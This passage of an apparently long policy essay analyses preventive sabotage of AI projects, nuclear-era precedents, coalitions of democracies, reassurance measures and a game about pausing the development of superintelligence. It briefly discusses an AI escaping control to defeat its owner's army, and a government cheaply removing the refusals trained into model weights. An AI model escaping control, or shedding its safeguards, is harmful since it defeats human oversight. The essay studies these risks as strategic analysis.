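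| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through attacks | 60% | China could not trust American promises | It would fear escalation |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% | Most Americans would rather avoid a world war | Leaders may refuse to look weak |

Each estimate assumes that the premises above it hold, so multiplying them gives the chance that all three do, which is about 25 percent.

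Peter Wildeford and Delaney had earlier questioned whether either country could get far enough ahead, since their AI is only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence explosion could turn those months into an overwhelming advantage. That is possible, but China has nothing to fear if progress is slow enough for it to keep up, and it may not notice in time to respond if progress is too fast. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned that recursive self-improvement might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years.

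Chinese intelligence would also have to understand what it observed. Even METR's evaluators, who had access to Anthropic, were very uncertain how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and spies would probably know less. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, so no single moment would look like the last chance to act.

China's nuclear weapons affect the first and third premises in opposite ways. If Chinese leaders trust their arsenal to survive, they have less reason to fear American superintelligence. But the arsenal would also discourage the United States from retaliating if China attacked. Chinese leaders would therefore be most tempted to attack if they thought their deterrent still worked but would soon stop working.

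### Whether the threat would work

Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, writing for RAND, argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think a much smaller attack would be enough, because the hardware is so concentrated. They are probably right that an attacker could interrupt a large training run. Stopping a national effort is much harder, because copies of the model stored elsewhere and the researchers' knowledge would survive the destruction of a data centre.

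A vague red line might also fail. Delaney notes that the United States could expand its computing power gradually, so that China never had an obvious moment to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ambiguous threats can deter. They point out that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never specified exactly what would trigger retaliation. But a laboratory could hand its research over to AI without outsiders knowing, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout.

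Even a credible threat might not persuade the leader to stop. Rehman and colleagues objected that giving up a project is about as bad for the leader as losing it to sabotage, and Abecassis made a similar argument. Suppose the project would be worth 100 to the leader if it succeeded, and sabotage has a 90 percent chance of destroying it. Ignoring running costs, continuing is worth 10 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the leader should continue. To change that, a successful attack would also have to do at least 11 worth of damage to other things the leader values. If sabotage had only a 50 percent chance of working, the extra damage would have to reach 100. A threat against AI alone is therefore weak unless sabotage is almost certain to work, and threatening much more begins to resemble ordinary war.

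Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if it does not stop the race. The leader might choose safer research methods or divert money from faster progress to protection. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least learn how determined it was. These benefits are much smaller than the benefit of preventing a bid for dominance.

Mazarr and his colleagues also feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's laboratories for signs of danger. Hendrycks and Khoja blame that risk on the race to superintelligence, which would frighten states with or without MAIM. That is partly right, but making sabotage an accepted policy could still make governments quicker to use it.

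*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper when they write that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They make an exception for a visible intelligence explosion, which might lead a government to run risks like those of the Cuban missile crisis.

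The newsletter Import AI infers from the RAND work that people who explain AI's potential to governments may be making war more likely, because an attack is most likely if leaders believe AI could become very powerful.

Delaney's argument also depends mostly on this belief. The more firmly Chinese leaders expected to lose their independence, the more risk they would accept and the harder it would be for Americans to dismiss their threats, so raising the estimate for the first premise would raise the other two as well. Taken alone, the first premise matters least, because making it certain would raise the overall estimate from 25 percent to only 36, while making either of the others certain would raise it to 42. China's tolerance of open releases suggests that its leaders do not yet expect to lose their independence.

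### The Soviet bomb and the Chinese bomb

States have faced similar choices about nuclear weapons. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons once that country started making them. The expected shift in power was huge, and for three years the Soviet Union had no bomb to retaliate with.

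The United States did not launch a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that this alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender. A long war would have followed, in which the Soviet army might have taken Western Europe. American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. When the commander of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, publicly called for a preventive strike in 1950, the Air Force suspended him.

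China's programme was a much easier target. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against it or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. The following spring Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of a strike, which would delay the bomb by a few years at best. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack.

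China tested a nuclear bomb a month later. American intelligence had recently predicted no test before the end of the year and had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium. The feared consequences turned out to be fairly mild. In 1972 President Nixon visited Beijing, and the two countries began to work together against the Soviet Union.

Powell's condition explains both decisions reasonably well. In the Soviet case, the shift in power was large, but so were the expected losses from war. In the Chinese case, the expected losses were smaller, but officials decided that the shift was small. Moral objections, which the condition leaves out, also mattered, especially in the 1940s. American intelligence misjudged the timing of both nuclear programmes, even though each needed reactors or enrichment plants and ended in an explosion, and progress inside an AI laboratory is harder to see.

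### Israel's attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Iraq was fighting Iran and had no nuclear weapons, so it could do little in response.

Supporters of the raid argue that without it Saddam Hussein might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, found that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that French technicians and international inspectors would have watched it. Before the attack, Iraq had explored the idea of a bomb without fully committing to it. Afterwards, Saddam launched a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. That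 programme was probably within a few years of producing a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it.

The raid did not end Iraq's programme, though nobody can know how the programme would have developed otherwise. Sabotage against an AI project might have a similar effect by turning a commercial laboratory into a secret national programme with more money and better protection. That programme would be harder to hide than Iraq's because large AI data centres use so much electricity, although better algorithms could reduce the computing power it needed.

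Israel also bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's 1969 threat to attack China, which it did not carry out, is the nearest case of a state preparing such a strike against a nuclear-armed rival.

### Protecting a project from attack

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to deter a preventive attack on AI. A state can make the attack unlikely to succeed by hiding or duplicating its facilities. It can threaten to retaliate, which works best against open attacks because a state cannot easily punish sabotage it cannot trace. Or it can offer its rival reasons to prefer peace, such as shared technology or more openness about its plans.

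These methods partly conflict. Better protection makes an attack less tempting, but a rival might see it as preparation for a final push to superintelligence. Openness can reassure a rival, but it can also show the rival where to strike. Mueller thinks backup facilities and better ways of tracing attacks are especially attractive because they threaten nobody. Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy builds on such resilience and leaves open how fast the United States should develop AI. Mazarr would add formal American and Chinese pledges not to attack each other's AI programmes, though he doubts that pledges alone would be enough.

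Mueller also points out that China might prefer to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. In that case, sabotage would damage the research China wanted to copy.

AI facilities could also come under attack for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. A war over Taiwan could give the United States and China a reason to attack each other's computing infrastructure.

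The leading country might also attack first to keep its lead. Jacob Stokes of CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse how it might step in to keep China from reaching AGI. Stokes also thinks Washington should consider even military strikes on Chinese data centres if China made a surprise breakthrough. A leading country that could repeatedly destroy rivals' AI projects and survive the response would be close to a decisive strategic advantage. Against China, it would first have to overcome the threat of nuclear retaliation.

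## Projects shared by allies, and whether a leader could bind itself

Rivals have less reason to attack a leading AI project if they share in it, or if they believe its owner will not use the result to destroy them. The best-known plans for a shared project include only democracies, and their goal is military superiority over everyone else.

### The case for a coalition of democracies

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States and its allies need to reach superintelligence about two years before China. That lead would let them stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure they still controlled their AI, which they would not risk with a lead of only two months. Aschenbrenner sees little hope in a treaty, because a country that cheated for a few months might gain a decisive advantage. When the superpowers cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each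 kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained either side little.

In Aschenbrenner's plan, the coalition would offer China a deal once China could see that it was going to lose. The coalition would leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous AI. Aschenbrenner compares this to American help with nuclear power for countries that gave up nuclear weapons. But the United States never got the Soviet Union, its main rival, to accept that bargain.

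Amodei proposed a similar "entente" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The democracies would secure their own chip supply, keep chips from their adversaries and gain "robust military superiority". They would also share AI's benefits with any country that supported them, until the remaining adversaries preferred joining to fighting. He returned to the idea in June 2026 and, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, compared a fight between a nation with AI and one without it to Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

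### Why critics reject the race

The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the entente would start a "suicide race". He argued that both sides lose if either one finishes, because neither could control what it had built. He proposed that both countries build only AI tools that people can control. Aschenbrenner also worries about control but thinks the problem could be solved with enough time, so the size of the lead matters much more to him than to Tegmark.

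Even if control worked, the advantage might not be decisive. Mateusz, in a 2025 paper on AI arms races for the research group Convergence Analysis, asks what the coalition would do then. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, took years to prepare, and China would be a much harder target. Mateusz sees no point in racing for an advantage the coalition would never use. That goes too far, since a coalition could also use a lead to defend itself. But advocates of racing have said little about how they would turn a modest lead into lasting safety.

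In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the premises behind a race to superintelligence, which are that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and act rationally. On these premises, a rival has reason to attack the project or steal its results. An AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's army if it escaped control. Only very fast progress could create so large a military lead, leaving little time to learn how to control the AI. If control did work, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to overthrow their own government.

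Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a government thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better if *q* is more than 1/9. Inspections would not have to be very reliable to create that much trust.

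The result depends heavily on the assumption that a lone racer can expect a payoff of 2. If that payoff were 9.5, *q* would have to exceed two thirds. If it were above 10, as Aschenbrenner would presumably assume, each side should race whatever the other does.

Katzke and Futerman also expect inspections to be easier for superintelligence than for AI in general, because such a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. This looks less certain now that better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress.

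### Who would control a shared project

A junior partner in a shared project can lose its rights, as Britain did in the 1940s. In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Quebec that neither country would use atomic bombs against anyone else without the other's consent. British scientists joined the American project, but the main plants and the finished bombs were in the United States. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets with foreign countries, including Britain. In 1948 Britain also gave up its right of consent over the use of the bomb.

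An AI coalition with all its data centres in the United States would leave the other members in much the same position. Aschenbrenner wants the largest clusters there to keep them away from dictatorships. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns that undemocratic governments could seize data centres on their territory and use the AI inside. But the ability to seize a data centre would also protect a democratic member, since Japan, for example, would be harder to ignore if it hosted a third of the project's chips.

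Voting rules in a shared project could favour small members or large ones. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, each member state has one vote, however much it pays. In the International Monetary Fund, votes depend mostly on economic size, and the United States alone can block major decisions, which need 85 percent of the votes. With most of the computing power, the United States would probably demand a similar veto in a shared AI project.

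Votes matter less if a member has its own copy of the model weights and enough chips to run the model. It could ignore the others and cheaply remove any refusals that the developers had trained into the model. Giving every member a copy would protect them all from being cut off, but the coalition could no longer restrain any of them. The members could instead divide the encryption keys among themselves, so that no government could run the model alone. Each would then have a veto over its use, which might be intolerable during a war.

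Including China in a wider project would remove the main motive for attacking that project. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, the only body in the world that would be allowed to build the most advanced AI. China and the United States would have to show each other methods they now keep secret, and either could leave with what it had learned. A coalition of democracies would be easier to form, though it too could split after winning.

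### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to share a potentially decisive technology with its main rival. In June 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect all countries. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

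The two sides could not agree on who should go first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after disarming, the Americans would have known how to make more. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and agree on controls later. The United States would have given up its bombs without being able to check that the Soviet Union was keeping to the ban.

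In July, while the talks continued, the Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. In December the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in his country, and his scientists had started their first reactor five days before the vote. Still, an AI leader that offered to share later would face the same objection, because its rival would have to give up its best protection first. Aschenbrenner's deal looks even harder to trust, since the coalition would make the offer only when China had no good alternative.

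### How a leader could show restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals without giving up its lead. The rivals' greatest fear, which the paper calls "trampling", is that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival as countries. To fear this, a rival must believe that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it this way.

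Because all of this is uncertain, partial reassurance might be enough to keep China from attacking. Suppose being trampled would do China 100 units of harm, and a preventive attack that was sure to work would do it 30. China should then attack if it thinks the risk of being trampled is above 30 percent. If it sees a 50 percent chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then trample it, the overall risk is 40 percent. If reassurance lowered the 80 percent to 50 percent, the overall risk would fall to 25 percent, and China should wait. The reassurance would need to last only until China caught up.

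Like any rising state, the leader would be hard to hold to its promises once it is stronger, when today's penalties might look trivial to it and domination more tempting. If domination is worth *V* to an aggressive government, it will keep its promise only if it would lose at least *V* by breaking it. Spending money in advance to prove good intentions does not help, because an aggressive government would also spend it to avoid being attacked, and the money is gone whether or not the government keeps its word.

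| Measure | Cost to the leader | What a rival could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public promises and regular talks | Damage to its reputation if it breaks them | The words, but not the intentions |
| Rules about sovereignty in the documents that define how its AI should behave | Fewer permitted uses | The published rules, but not whether secret models follow them |
| More power for Congress over first strikes and secret weapons | Slower decisions and less secrecy | The law, but not every secret programme |
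| Chips held in another country | It could lose them | The chips held there, but not those elsewhere |
| Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | It cannot use them to strike first | Very little without intrusive inspections |
| Automatic shutdown of its own key systems if it strikes first | A false alarm could disable them | Very little without intrusive inspections |

Patell and Guest expect that none of the first three would be enough alone, but think that several together might be. The details would matter. For example, one bill to strengthen Congress's war powers defined a significant conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, but an AI-assisted first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

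Keeping American chips abroad looks like the most practical of the stronger measures. The United States could still use them remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked another country. To keep its chips, the United States would have to attack the host at the same time as its main target. If half of American computing power were abroad, and the total doubled every seven months, losing that half would set the country back about seven months. That loss would matter, but it probably would not stop a government that thought it could dominate the world.

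The last two measures could in principle make a first strike impossible or ruinous. But someone would have to build sensors that neither side could fool, and show that the leader had no other weapons. A lock that disabled a missile outside a permitted area would be easier to design, because it would only have to detect the missile's location. The leader could still use its AI to design new weapons without locks.

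Restraint could also backfire if new limits on AI weapons convinced a rival that such weapons were close. And the United States would start with a poor record, having left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and cut off its partners' access to Claude Mythos in 2026.

### A game about pausing

A leader could instead agree to pause the development of superintelligence. Critics assume that each country would do better by continuing while its rival paused. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with a game in which two countries each choose to race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both get −*C*. The chance of this is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

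Take two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, so *W* is 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to about 82 percent under the model's main assumption about technological uncertainty. Its expected payoff is then

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This is more than 0.5 only if *C* is below about 1.6. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each country should do whatever it expects the other to do, as in the trust dilemma. If *C* is above 8.9, each country should pause even if its rival races. If one country is well ahead, it may choose to pause while the weaker one races to overtake it.

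The result therefore depends mainly on how bad governments think losing control would be. In this example, a *C* of 0 means it would be as bad as domination by the rival. A pause would hold only if governments considered it much worse than that. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which implies an enormous *C*. But Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that considers losing control and domination by the rival equally bad, and in this game that government would race.

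Roussel and colleagues infer from expert warnings, polls and safety summits that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the United States made AI dominance official policy. The model is also of little use for assessing a lasting ban, because in it one country still wins the race to superintelligence after both have paused.

### Whether a well-meaning hegemon would be acceptable

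Mateusz points out that people who favour racing usually assume, without defending the assumption, that it would be good for a well-meaning coalition of democracies to win and keep control of its AI. One defence is that the alternative could be worse. Amodei fears that autocracies will use AI to watch and manipulate their people so thoroughly that nobody can ever overthrow them. A dominant coalition could limit such abuses. It could also enforce a worldwide ban on engineered diseases, which separate states might never manage.

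Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he does not know which values are right and trusts societies to experiment and correct their mistakes. That is a good reason to prefer a democratic hegemon to a dictator, but also a reason to prefer no hegemon. People in Brazil or India could not vote the coalition's leaders out. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

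A critic in Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". Amodei also worries about democracies, which he compares to an immune system that could turn on the body, and he wants firm limits on what they do with AI at home. Foreigners would need similar protection, but they could not demand it through those democracies' courts or elections.

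How acceptable a hegemon would be depends on what it controls and whether others can remove it. Many governments might accept a coalition that only inspected dangerous laboratories and very large data centres, gave outsiders votes, and needed their approval every ten years to continue. Far fewer would let it decide how they should govern themselves. Even the limited version would depend on the coalition giving up its power if outsiders refused to renew it.
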